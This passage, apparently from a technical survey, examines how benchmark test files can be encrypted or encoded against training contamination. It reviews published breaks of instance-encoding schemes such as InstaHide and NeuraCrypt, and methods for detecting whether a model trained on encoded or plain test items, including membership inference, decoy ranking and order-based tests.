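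Encryption protects only stored copies of the test file, because an evaluator has to show the model each question in a form it can read. Once the evaluation runs, the readable question is in the prompt, and perhaps in the logs of the evaluator and of the company that runs the model. This is why Jacovi and colleagues advise against sending test data to a company that may train on it.

Reference answers are easier to protect because the tested model never needs them. An evaluator can encrypt the answers, or hash them if they are short and exact, and score the model's output elsewhere. A company that has kept the questions can still have someone work out the answers.

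Some details of a question can stay encrypted if they serve only as labels. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave their court-case model each question with four relevant passages from the files, encrypting the names and locations in both. It scored 0.847, about the same as the 0.86 the untrained model scored with unencrypted passages. The custody question still makes sense if each parent's name is an arbitrary string that stays the same throughout the prompt, but not if "custody" is encrypted too. The method also fails for questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?", because the model needs to know which country the name refers to.

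Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, is a partial exception to the rule about readable prompts. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how a user could encrypt a question, have the company's server run the model on the ciphertext, and decrypt the result at home. The company would have no readable question to keep. According to the survey, such computations are often several orders of magnitude slower, and the encrypted data can be much larger than the original.

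Even under homomorphic encryption, a model must process a question's content to answer it. The encryption hides the question from the people who run the server. A sealed computing environment, like the one in the pilot that Isaac and colleagues describe, does the same with much less computation. Neither method would help if the model had already trained on a readable copy or could find the published answers during the test.

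## Why an encoding that a model can learn from can be told apart

Hospitals would like outsiders to train models on their X-rays without seeing patients' data, much as Liu and colleagues wanted a company to train on court cases without reading the names. Homomorphic encryption could allow this in principle, but it is slow, so several research groups have looked for an encoding that hides the data and still lets ordinary training software work directly on the encoded version.

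Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, call this approach instance encoding. The owner encodes each training example and releases the encoded set, often with readable labels such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", so that anyone can train a model on it with standard tools. An evaluation set doesn't need to be learnable while encoded, because the evaluator decodes it before use. A training set does if its owner wants others to train on it without decoding it. An auditor may then want to know whether the training set contains test questions.

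An encoder can easily achieve either usefulness or privacy alone. It can be perfectly useful by changing nothing, or perfectly private by turning every example into the same string.

### A classifier already wins the game

An encoding that a model can learn from conflicts with IND-CPA, by the same argument that rules out a program for guessing encrypted answer letters. Suppose an ordinary learner, trained on encoded questions with readable labels, can tell encoded science questions from encoded history questions 75% of the time. An observer with access to the encoder can train the same kind of classifier and use it to play the IND-CPA game with one science question and one history question. If the classifier is still right 75% of the time when the two texts are of equal length, the observer's advantage is 0.5.

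This attack works on both deterministic and randomised encodings, and the observer doesn't need the key. An ordinary learner can therefore learn practically nothing about a text except its length from an encoding that passes IND-CPA. This supports the untested claim by Liu and colleagues that their model could not have matched up names under a randomised cipher. The argument doesn't apply to homomorphic encryption, because the model's answers are also encrypted, so the observer can't read the label.

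The owner of an encoded training set can fairly object that they publish the labels anyway, so they lose nothing if an observer can work out a label from an encoding. They want to hide everything else, such as which patient an X-ray belongs to.

### Two games with matching labels

Carlini and colleagues designed their games to meet this objection. In the dataset game, the observer chooses a labelling rule and n + 1 examples. Two of the examples are candidates and must have the same label. The challenger tosses a coin to pick one candidate, adds it to the other n - 1 examples, encodes the resulting set, and gives the encoding to the observer. The observer must then say which candidate was included.

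This is close to the list game with a single differing position, but the encoding has no secret key. Anyone can run the encoder on any text, so the repeat query breaks any encoding that treats each example separately and deterministically. The published theorems go further and also cover randomised encodings.

In the instance game, the observer sees the encoding of only one candidate. The encoder may blend that candidate with other examples drawn at random, as some published schemes do.

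### Whole sets: an advantage of order 1/n

The theorem for the dataset game applies when models trained on the encoded data label ordinary, unencoded examples with at least 51% accuracy. Some observer then has an advantage of at least

(0.99 - 2δ) / 3n

where δ is the probability that training fails to reach 51%.

The proof starts with two sets of questions. One has the label "yes" for science and "no" for everything else, and the other has these labels reversed. To tell their encodings apart, the observer trains a model on the encoded set and asks it about fresh questions. If it mostly says "yes" to science, the labels were the ordinary ones. This gives an advantage of 0.99 - 2δ. (At exactly 51% accuracy it takes about 17,000 fresh questions, not the 1,000 in the printed proof, but the observer can draw as many as they like.)

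Reversing the labels breaks the rules of the game, though, because both sets have to follow the same labelling. The proof gets around this with another rule, for example "yes" for hard questions, and a chain of four sets:

- A: all questions, with "yes" for science.
- B: hard science questions with "yes", and easy questions on other subjects with "no".
- C: hard questions on other subjects with "yes", and easy science questions with "no".
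- D: all questions, with "no" for science.

Sets A and B both follow the science rule, B and C both follow the hardness rule, and C and D both follow the reversed science rule. The observer can tell A from D with an advantage of 0.99 - 2δ, so it can tell apart at least one of the pairs A and B, B and C, or C and D with at least a third of that advantage. If the examples in that pair are exchanged one at a time, as in the hybrid argument, the observer can detect at least one exchange with an advantage of at least (0.99 - 2δ)/(3n).

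The scale of the advantage matters when putting in numbers. Carlini and colleagues define advantage without the doubling, so it can't exceed 0.5, but their theorem for the instance game allows values close to 0.99. Their proofs subtract one probability from another, as the formula p1 - p0 does, so the bounds belong on the scale from 0 to 1.

For n = 1,000 and δ near 0, the guaranteed advantage is 0.00033. The observer is right about 50.017% of the time, and would have to play about nine million times before its expected score exceeded chance by one standard deviation. This advantage is far above the bound of 1 in 2^55 for AES, but too small to worry the owner of a training set.

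The guarantee is weak partly because it covers even an "encoder" that trains a model on all 1,000 examples and releases only the model, which might depend very little on any one of them. The figure is also a minimum, and a particular encoding can leak far more. If the two sets differ in every example, the same proof gives an advantage of about 0.33 for at least one of the three steps, whatever the size of the set.

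### Single items: many classifiers at once

The instance game gives a much stronger result when one encoding supports many classification tasks. The observer picks many labelling rules, such as whether a question concerns science, whether it is hard, or whether it mentions a number. For each rule, they encode their own examples and train a classifier on them. They then run every classifier on the challenge and compare the predicted labels with the true labels for text 0, which they know. If few differ, they guess "text 0".

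Suppose there are 150 rules, each of which splits the questions in half independently of the others. An unrelated question disagrees with text 0 on about half the rules, and on fewer than 40% of them less than once in a hundred times. If the classifiers are wrong 10% of the time on average, the encoding of text 0 itself can produce disagreement on more than 40% of the rules at most a quarter of the time. The advantage is at least

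0.99 - 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.74

In general, the bound is 0.99 - ε/γ, where ε is the classifiers' average error and γ is the threshold for disagreement. With an error of 25% and the same threshold, the bound is still 0.365, about a thousand times the bound for a set of 1,000 examples. Real questions may not supply 150 independent rules, but a training set comes closer to doing so the more tasks it is useful for.

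An owner could tailor the encoding to a single task. In the extreme case, the encoder replaces each X-ray with its diagnosis. A model can then learn the task perfectly, and two X-rays with the same diagnosis can't be told apart because they have the same encoding. This works only because the encoder has already solved the problem that the model was supposed to learn. Carlini and colleagues prove more generally that if an encoding for one task is both useful and private, one can extract an almost perfect classifier from it by encoding an item many times and taking a majority vote of the trained model's answers. They conclude that if nobody can learn a task with more than 95% accuracy, nobody can learn it privately with much more than 50% accuracy on the encoded data.

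### InstaHide: random, but recognisable

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed encrypting each training image with a "one-time secret key". In the version they released as a public challenge, the encoder blends two private images with four public ones in random proportions, then randomly flips the sign of each pixel value. It also blends the labels in the same proportions.

The phrase recalls the one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher that combines a message with a random key of equal length. A one-time pad makes every possible message equally likely, whereas a random sign turns 0.3 into either 0.3 or -0.3 and leaves the number's size visible.

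The challenge consisted of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images. Carlini and colleagues attacked it as follows.

1. They dropped the signs, which undoes the flipping.
2. They trained a neural network, on other images, to judge whether two encodings share a private image. It was right 91% of the time on images it had not seen.
3. They sorted the encodings into 100 groups, one for each private image. Comparing an encoding with four members of a group, instead of one, raised the accuracy to 96%.
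4. For each private image, they searched for the picture that best explained its encodings. The blended labels revealed most of the proportions, and the public images largely averaged out as noise.

The attack took less than an hour and recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images. Blending in more public images doesn't help, because their sum behaves even more like random noise.

InstaHide never gives the same output twice in practice, so searching for an identical string fails. The repeat query still works in the IND-CPA game if the observer requests an encoding of image 0 and uses the network to predict whether it shares a source with the challenge. If the 91% accuracy holds equally for matching and non-matching pairs, the advantage is 0.82 (derived here, not published). Fresh randomness protects against the repeat query only if it also hides whether two encodings share a source.

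Releasing just one encoding of each image would prevent the grouping. Carlini and colleagues also tested this case, with one private and three public images in each blend, and assumed that the attacker had the collection of public images. They identified all three public images in 69 of 100 cases, and could then subtract them to leave the private one.

### NeuraCrypt: one secret network for every image

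In *NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021), the hospital creates a neural network with random weights, keeps the weights secret as a key, and runs every X-ray through the network. The network cuts an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 square patches, turns each patch into a list of 2,048 numbers, and mixes in a code for the patch's position. It then shuffles the patches into a new order for each image.

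Models learned well from these encodings. Yala and colleagues measured AUC, which is 50 for a classifier that ranks patients at random and 100 for one that always ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Models trained on one hospital's X-rays averaged 80, whether the images were encoded or plain. Models trained on another hospital's X-rays averaged 79 with encoded images and 77 with plain ones.

Only the shuffling changes from one encoding to the next. An observer who has the same X-ray encoded twice gets the same 256 lists in a different order, and can sort both sets and compare them. The published design therefore fails IND-CPA almost as directly as a deterministic cipher does.

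The researchers also released a public challenge in which the attacker, without access to the encoder, has to match a set of X-rays to their encodings, which are given in random order. A random matching gets one pair right on average, however large the set. In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) matched all 14,643 images correctly in under six hours on one machine.

They first generated random networks of their own and trained a program to judge whether an encoded patch came from a given plain patch, which it did with up to 80% accuracy. Combining the patches of an image raised the accuracy above 95%. The resulting match was still right for only a few per cent of the images, because each image had thousands of wrong partners, so even a small error rate produced many false matches. The position codes revealed how the encoder had shuffled the patches. Putting the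 patches back in order improved the matching, and the better matching helped to correct the order, until after a few rounds every pair was right.

The attackers could also train a copy of the secret network. They calculate that about 60 images with their correct encodings contain enough numbers to determine all its weights. Someone with such a copy can encode new images without the owner's help, which amounts to having encoder access.

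### A game that forbids the repeat query

The 2020 theorems are about encodings without a key. For NeuraCrypt, Carlini and colleagues defined two games in which the challenger holds a secret key. In the no-instance game, the observer sees only the challenge. In the chosen-instance game, the observer can also request encodings of anything except the two candidates.

| Game | Secret key? | What the observer can have encoded | Labels of the two candidates |
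|---|---|---|---|
| IND-CPA | Yes | Anything, including the candidates | Any |
| Dataset and instance games (2020) | No | Anything | Same |
| No-instance game (2021) | Yes | Nothing | Same |
| Chosen-instance game (2021) | Yes | Anything except the candidates | Same |

The exception matters a great deal for deterministic schemes. Yala and colleagues described an ideal encoding that secretly shuffles all possible items with the same label, so that each item is encoded as one of them. In a tiny version with four geography questions, about Peru, Cuba, Chad and Fiji, the observer names Peru and Cuba as candidates and has the other two encoded. Chad comes out as Cuba, and Fiji as Fiji. The codes "Peru" and "Chad" are left for the two candidates, and either assignment is equally likely. Whichever code the challenger shows, the observer can only guess, so their advantage is 0.

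The same encoding fails IND-CPA completely because it is deterministic, so the repeat query reveals which item was encoded. A builder who reads that a scheme is secure against "chosen instances" should therefore check whether the observer could choose the item in question. SIV should also do well in the chosen-instance game for texts of equal length, because its own security game also rules out repeated queries.

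The ideal encoding is learnable because it encodes science items as science items and geography items as geography items. To do that, the encoder must be able to determine every item's label. Carlini and colleagues prove that this is true of any encoding that preserves each item's label and gives items with the same label identically distributed encodings when the key is random. Given such an encoder and one example of each of two labels, one can encode both examples under many keys, train a model on the results, and classify any new item by encoding it repeatedly and taking a majority vote of the model's predictions. Two examples contain almost no information about how to label other items, so that information must come from the encoder, and a random neural network built without access to the labels can't supply it.

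### Whether real attackers have the plaintexts

Yala and colleagues had reported in their appendix that NeuraCrypt "cannot defend against plaintext attacks", and they didn't dispute the break. In a statement that Carlini and colleagues printed with their paper, they argue that the break assumes an unrealistic attacker, because someone who already has every X-ray in plain form has no reason to attack the encodings. They say a realistic attacker has the encoded set, other public X-rays, and perhaps a few of the originals. Their challenge for that setting, which asks the attacker to reconstruct the secret network, was still unsolved.

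Carlini and colleagues reply that cryptographers gave up this standard decades ago, because attacks that need known plaintexts tend to develop into attacks that don't. A hospital can't withdraw an encoded dataset once others have copied it, so the encoding has to withstand future attacks as well. Attackers can also obtain some plaintexts easily, for example by having an X-ray taken at the hospital as a patient and asking for a copy.

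Carlini and colleagues add that a scheme could pass the unsolved challenge while publishing every image, by releasing each one with a random code attached, because nobody could reconstruct the rule for the codes. Yala and colleagues reply that their challenge also counts recovering the images as a break. That seems to answer this example, but it doesn't affect the point about patients. Carlini and colleagues concede that their attack requires known plaintexts, and that NeuraCrypt was safe for the time being where only encodings were public.

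For evaluation data, the dispute depends on what the observer wants to know. Someone who runs a membership test has the plaintext by definition. An auditor with the 5,000 public MATH problems and a developer's encoded training set wants to know whether the set contains those problems, so the argument that someone who already has the plaintext has no reason to attack the encoding doesn't apply. The auditor's task is much closer to the challenge that Carlini and colleagues solved.

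In that challenge, every image the attacker held had a match among the encodings, so the program only had to find the best overall pairing. The auditor doesn't know whether any of the problems are present, so the 100% success rate may not carry over. But an auditor who can recover the secret encoder from a few dozen known pairs can encode each problem and search for the result.

A hidden test that nobody has taken is closer to the setting Yala and colleagues had in mind, because an outsider has only the encoded file and perhaps last year's questions. This changes as people use the test. Contributors know the questions they wrote, and the companies whose models take it may keep the prompts. Copies of the encoded file stay online, so an encoding that was adequate on the first day may later have to withstand observers who know many of the items.

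### Private encodings since NeuraCrypt

Later work has mostly aimed at weaker goals than indistinguishability. *Syfer* (Yala, Quach and colleagues, 2022) combines random secret layers with layers trained to confuse an attacker. Yala and colleagues measured how many guesses an attacker needs to match one image to its encoding, given 10,000 of each. Blind guessing takes about 10,000 attempts on average. Their attacker needed 8,411 against Syfer and one against InstaHide. Encoding reduced accuracy somewhat, with an average AUC of 78 on encoded X-rays and 86 on plain ones. The attacker was a trained neural network, so a better one might need fewer guesses. Yala and colleagues also state that, unlike IND-CPA, their test doesn't let the attacker query the owner's encoder. One secret network encodes the whole dataset, so an attacker allowed such queries could presumably defeat it by submitting the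 same image again.

Other researchers try to limit how accurately anyone can reconstruct the original. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023) derives such a limit for encoders that add noise. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026) extend it to deterministic encoders in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*. They take the 2020 theorems to mean that an encoding can't be both strongly indistinguishable and useful, so a weaker guarantee is needed. Their bound depends on what the encoder discards. An attacker can fill in the discarded information only by guessing from what such data usually looks like, and the harder it is to guess, the larger the minimum reconstruction error.

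Like PRIV, this kind of guarantee offers little assurance that membership is hidden. If an encoder deletes every second letter, nobody can reliably reconstruct an unfamiliar question, but anyone who has the Peru question can delete the same letters and look for a match.

*Decoy* (Segalini, Soi and colleagues, 2026) studies encoded numbers, such as a building's electricity use, that a company learns to predict without seeing the real values. Against several earlier encodings, an attacker who knew only the range of possible values could estimate them with up to 95% less squared error than by always guessing the midpoint. The paper's method reshapes the data so that it looks alike in every direction, then applies a secret rotation. None of the range-based attacks they tried on its strongest versions beat guessing the midpoint. They also prove a limit on reconstruction under idealised conditions,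 but this again leaves open whether an attacker could infer membership.

For text, several recent schemes replace each token with another according to a secret table. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) acknowledges that the result is in effect a substitution cipher that preserves how often each token occurs. Like any one-to-one replacement, it also preserves where tokens recur. In "the name of the capital of the region", the first, fourth and seventh words match, as do the third and sixth, and they still match after encoding. A question of a hundred words usually repeats enough of them to make its pattern distinctive, so an observer could search for a known question without the table or access to the encoder. This membership test is derived from the schemes' design.

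In *AlienLM*, Kim and Kang (2026) fine-tuned four models on text encoded with such a table. On average, each model kept more than 81% of its original score across seven tests. They make no formal claim of security, but they report that attackers recovered fewer than 0.22% of tokens in most of their experiments, even with 1,000 known pairs of plain and encoded texts. That figure measures how well an attacker can extend the table beyond the known pairs. The pairs already reveal about 20,000 tokens, probably including most of the common ones, so an observer could encode many ordinary questions and search for them.

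The table's replacements also have to preserve some meaning, because models kept only about 48% to 73% of their scores when Kim and Kang replaced tokens at random. AlienLM therefore gives priority to replacements with related meanings. In one of their examples, "Please rotate the AWS access key" becomes "Bitte Rotation a Laws accessibility keyValue". An observer who only had to choose between this sentence and one about the capital of Peru could do it by eye, although an attacker who had to recover the exact tokens might fail on most of them.

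## What a trained model reveals about the encoded items it has seen

An observer can query a developer's model to test whether the developer trained it on an encoded test file. A language model predicts a string better after training on it many times, even if the string looks random and is unreadable without the key. The observer can use membership inference to check for this improvement.

### The membership-inference game

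Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, defined membership inference as a game much like IND-CPA.

1. The challenger draws n items at random from a source, such as a large pool of exam questions, and trains a model on them.
2. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads, they pick one of the n training items at random. On tails, they draw a fresh item from the source.
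3. The observer receives the item, access to the model, the number n and a full description of the source.
4. The observer guesses how the coin landed.

The advantage is again 2 Pr[correct guess] - 1. It equals the share of training items that the observer flags as seen minus the share of fresh items that they flag as seen.

The challenger must draw the fresh item from the whole source, including items that happen to be in the training set. Otherwise, an observer can gain an advantage without looking at the model, as Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) show in *SoK*, a survey of such games. Suppose half the questions in the pool are copies of the Peru question, and the challenger never uses a training item as the fresh one. The Peru question is almost certainly in the training set, so it can come up only on heads. An observer who says "heads" whenever they see it has an advantage of about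 0.5.

Salem and colleagues describe each game by what it hides, what the observer receives and who picks the challenge. The table lists these three features for IND-CPA and two of their games.

| | IND-CPA | Membership inference | Differential privacy distinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | Which of two texts the challenger encoded | Whether the item came from the training set | Which of two items the challenger added to the training set |
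| What the observer receives | The ciphertext and encoder access | The item, the model and a description of the source | The model, both items and the rest of the training set |
| Who picks the challenge | The observer | The challenger, at random | The observer |

The game measures average risk if the challenger picks the items at random, and an unusual item may be much more exposed than average. If the observer picks them, the game measures the worst case, as IND-CPA does.

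The game in the last column is the list game with one differing item, except that the challenger trains a model instead of encoding a file. The observer knows the training method and can run it, which corresponds to encoder access. The repeat query therefore works here too: if training is deterministic, the observer trains on one of the two sets and checks whether the result is the challenger's model. (This step is derived from the definitions.)

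Differentially private training adds randomness to limit how much a model reveals about whether it was trained on a particular item. Training is ε-differentially private if swapping one item changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Yeom and colleagues prove that an observer's advantage in the membership game is then at most e^ε - 1. This bound is about 0.11 for ε = 0.1, but it gives no guarantee when ε is above about 0.69, because it then exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage.

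### Why neither guarantee implies the other

Salem and colleagues work out which of their guarantees for models imply which others, but they don't include IND-CPA. The comparison here is derived.

Suppose a benchmark builder encrypts a test file with a scheme that passes IND-CPA, and a developer trains a model on a hundred copies of the encrypted file. An observer who has that file may find that the model predicts its strings unusually well, and so learn that the developer trained on them. The encryption hasn't failed, because the observer already had the strings and still can't read them.

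The trained model also gives an observer no noticeable advantage in learning the texts of the encoded items, if the scheme is IND-CPA secure against players with enough computing power to train that model. Such a player could take the challenge file, train the same model on it, and then do whatever the observer does. This assumes that the rest of the training data contains neither the key nor plain copies of the items.

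A trained model can reveal nothing about whether an item was in its training data even when the item's encoding provides no secrecy. For example, if a developer filters out a Base64 file before training, nobody can find traces of the file in the model, but anyone can still decode the file.

### Public or private, deterministic or randomised

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a model trained on an encoded copy of the Peru question. The possibilities in this table also follow from the definitions. "Probing" means checking whether the model predicts an exact string unusually well.

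| | Deterministic encoding | Randomised encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Public file | Anyone can probe for its strings. Anyone with encoder access can find the Peru question's string. | Anyone can probe for its strings. Only someone with the key can find the Peru question's string. |
| Private file | Anyone with encoder access can recreate the Peru question's string and probe for it. | Even someone with encoder access can't recreate the string, so they have nothing to probe for. |

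When the file is public, randomisation doesn't hide the fact that a model was trained on it, because every copy contains the same strings. Randomisation only prevents people without the key from matching strings to questions. If the builder publishes the key, as Jacovi and colleagues advise, anyone can match them.

A private file can still end up in training data, for example if a tester leaves a copy on an open server. If the encoding is deterministic, an observer with encoder access can encode the Peru question and test whether the model has memorised the result. This is the repeat query, run against the model instead of the file. Anyone can run Base64 or SHA-256, so if a model has memorised strings from a file encoded with either, keeping the file private doesn't prevent this test.

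With a randomised encoding, encoding the Peru question again produces a string the model has never seen. An observer with the key still couldn't reproduce the original string without the random value the builder used. They could try to get the model to output ciphertexts it has memorised and then decrypt them, but that is much harder than testing a known string.

### Ranking a string among decoys

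To probe for a string, an observer needs to know how well the model would have predicted it without training on it. The observer can estimate this from decoys, which are made the same way as the string but can't have been in the model's training data.

1. Take the true string from the encoded file.
2. Make 999 decoys by the same process, with fresh random choices.
3. Compute the model's loss on all 1,000 strings, with the same surrounding text each time.
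4. Rank the strings from lowest loss to highest.

If the model never saw the true string, the chance that this string ranks first, with the lowest loss, is at most 1 in 1,000. Ties count against the true string, so for any given model at most one of the 1,000 strings can rank first. The builder picked the true string at random, with each string equally likely, so the chance of having picked that one is 1/1000. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, prove more generally that the chance of an unseen true string ranking in the top k of N strings is at most k/N.

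Applying this to encoded files is an inference, and the decoys depend on the encoding. For a randomised cipher, someone with encoder access can create decoys by encrypting the same question 999 more times. For a deterministic cipher, anyone who knows the question can encrypt it under 999 random keys. For a hash, random hexadecimal strings can serve as decoys.

Base64 is harder to test because it involves no random choice. Encodings of 999 other questions aren't fair decoys, since some questions may be easier for a model to predict than others even if it has seen none of them. A builder can solve this by adding a random number to each item before encoding it. The observer then compares the true number with 999 other random numbers.

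The guarantee also requires that the builder's choice didn't affect the model in any other way. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random. A model that had never trained on her books would still rank "Harry Potter" above "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of other text about Harry Potter. People are less likely to discuss a ciphertext, but they do quote canary strings in blog posts. A first-place ranking therefore shows that the string reached the training data somehow, but not that the developer trained on a particular file.

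Testing many strings produces false alarms. If an observer tests all 500 strings in a file the model has never seen, the chance that at least one comes first is about 39%. But if the encoding is randomised, the chance that ten of them come first by luck is about 2 in 10 billion.

The test needs the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which many companies don't provide. A low rank also doesn't rule out that the developer trained on the evaluation data, because models don't memorise everything they train on.

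### How well models memorise random-looking strings

The best evidence that such a test can work on encoded text comes from *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024), by Wei, Wang and Jia. They looked for hashes, which occur naturally in posts about programming, in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. For each hash, they counted how often it occurred in the training data and compared BLOOM's loss on it with the model's loss on random strings of the same length.

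By one estimate, detection becomes reliable at about 90 occurrences. Longer hashes were easier to detect, and one SHA-512 hash, which has 128 digits, scored 10 standard deviations below the random strings after only 12 occurrences. Repeats within a single document helped detection less because they appeared in fewer separate training steps.

The detection threshold was 2 standard deviations, which would rank a string about 23rd among 1,000. Ranking first takes about 3.1 standard deviations, so the decoy test may need more than 90 copies of a short string. An encoded test question is usually longer than a SHA-512 hash, which should make it easier to detect once the model has memorised it.

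Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, studied how this memorisation happens by training models on the same random string up to 100 times. The models first learned which characters the string used and guessed among them, and only later learned which character came where. In the guessing stage, a model's loss on the string falls, but its loss on decoys with the same alphabet should fall too, so the decoy test wouldn't raise a false alarm.

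Strings that used 26 letters equally often took fewer repetitions to memorise than strings with only two letters, although they were harder to guess at first. Longer random strings took more repetitions. Ciphertext in Base64 uses 64 characters about equally often, so it may be easy to memorise for its length. The models were trained on little else while they learned these strings, so the repetition counts are a poor guide to ordinary training.

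### How the number of copies matters

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) directly measured the effect of repetition for ordinary test questions. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters from scratch and inserted MMLU questions into the training data, each a random number of times between 0 and 256. They then tried to tell the inserted questions from those left out.

The measure of success is AUC, which here is the probability that a random training item gets a higher membership score than a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. One method uses the loss alone, and the other, Min-K%++, focuses on the tokens that are least likely under the model.

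| Copies of each question | AUC, loss | AUC, Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.628 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.857 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.986 |

So a single copy of a single question is almost undetectable, but a whole test file may be detectable even if each question occurs only once. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, an AUC of 0.529 means that seen questions score about 0.1 standard deviations better than unseen ones. Averaged over 500 questions, this becomes a gap of about 2.3 standard deviations, which chance would produce about 1% of the time. (This calculation is derived, and it assumes that the observer knows what average to expect from an unseen file. Decoys could supply that.)

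The number of copies needed also depends on the model and its training. In Hubble, larger models needed fewer copies to memorise, while a larger training set weakened memorisation from the same number of copies. When questions appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. Frontier models are much larger and train on much more data, so it is hard to say how many copies they would need.

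Memorisation was also closely tied to the form of the text. Models that had trained on WinoGrande questions in multiple-choice form did worse on the fill-in-the-blank versions than on questions they had never seen. An observer looking for traces of an encoded file should therefore probe for the encoded strings rather than the plain questions.

Developers could use this kind of experiment to correct their models' test scores. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes adding some test items to the training data a known number of times, measuring how well the model memorises them, and using that to estimate how much contamination raised the score on other items. Its simulations use the Hubble models and test sets of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated.

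### The ordering test

An older method tests whether a model has memorized the order of the items in the file. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that most test sets have no natural order. If the builder shuffled the items before publishing them, a model that has never seen the file will not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders.

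In the simplest version, the observer computes the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for m random orders. If the published order has a higher probability than all of them, the p-value is 1/(m + 1). With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below about 0.01, so stronger evidence takes many more computations.

Oren and colleagues avoid this limit by dividing the file into about 50 groups of neighbouring items. Within each group, they compare the published order with the average over shuffled orders. They then use a standard statistical test to check whether the published order tends to do better across the groups.

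They tried this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, after adding ten test sets to its training data. The three sets that appeared once went undetected, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. The sets that appeared ten times had p-values below 1 in 10 billion. In further experiments, detection began to work at around four copies. They found little evidence of contamination in well-known open models of the time. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions, which is borderline given how many combinations of model and test set they tested.

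We have to derive whether the test would work on encoded files. If the builder encodes each item separately by the same rule, shuffling the encoded records is as harmless as shuffling the questions, so the protection against false alarms still applies. That protection fails if an encoding depends on the item's position, for example because the builder uses the entry number as a header or a counter as the nonce. The test can't be run if the builder encrypts the whole evaluation as one archive, because there are no separate records to shuffle.

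Testing whether a model has learned the order of the records would probably be less sensitive than decoy ranking. In a file of 500 records, knowing which one comes next removes about 9 bits of uncertainty, whereas memorising the ciphertext of a 590-character question removes about 4,700. A model may therefore recognise many of the records before it has learned their order.

An observer with the key can also run the ordering test on the decrypted questions. A positive result would suggest that the model was trained on them in plain text, perhaps because somebody posted a decrypted copy or a training pipeline decoded the file.

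### Membership inference on ordinary text

Most research on membership inference deals with text that nobody randomised in advance, and there the results are much weaker.

Several early successes at identifying training items came from flaws in the evaluation. The WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training items and articles from 2023 onwards as unseen ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a simple word-counting program, with no access to any model, recognised 94.7% of the training items while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The dates and topics alone gave the program an advantage of about 0.90.

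Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by testing models partway through training. The developers had shuffled the data, so the text the models had already trained on and the text they would train on next came from the same source. Wang and colleagues tried six published attacks on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The best AUC was 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.013, so none of the attacks did significantly better than guessing.

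Attacks that use much more compute do somewhat better. In LiRA, from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), the observer trains many reference models, some with the item and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tried this at scale, training more than 4,000 models. For target models trained for one pass over the recommended amount of data for their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. In another experiment, it rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten.

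Fine-tuning data is easier for an attacker to detect, since developers often train on a small dataset several times. The experiments in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), for example, use three passes over 10,000 examples. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an attack with an AUC of 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.77 for the 70B version on the Asclepius dataset. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen items, the attack caught about 12% of the smaller model's training items. Carlini and colleagues argue for judging attacks by how many training items they catch at a low false-positive rate, because an average can hide whether an attack ever identifies an item with confidence.

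A good AUC in the laboratory doesn't prove anything about a commercial model. Zhang and colleagues argue that an accuser has to show how often the attack would flag an item that the model hadn't trained on. Measuring this for a particular item would require retraining the model without it, which outsiders can't do. Newer articles differ from older ones, and an author's unpublished drafts differ from the finished text, so neither gives a fair comparison. Decoy ranking avoids the problem because the builder made a random choice before the developer collected the data. Encoded files therefore have an advantage over plain ones, provided that the encoding involves a random choice.

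### From membership to reconstruction

An observer can also use a membership test to recover items they don't have, if they can list enough candidates and test each one. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) proves when this works. For a training set of n items, the observer prepares n²/δ candidates, where δ is a small tolerated chance of failure. If the test's false-positive rate is of order δ²/n², then with high probability the observer recovers only genuine training items. The expected number recovered is proportional to the number that the test can recognise.

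For 500 items and δ = 0.01, this means 25 million candidates and a false-positive rate of about 4 in 10 billion. The decoy test with 999 decoys would wrongly flag about 25,000 of those candidates, so it is far too coarse.

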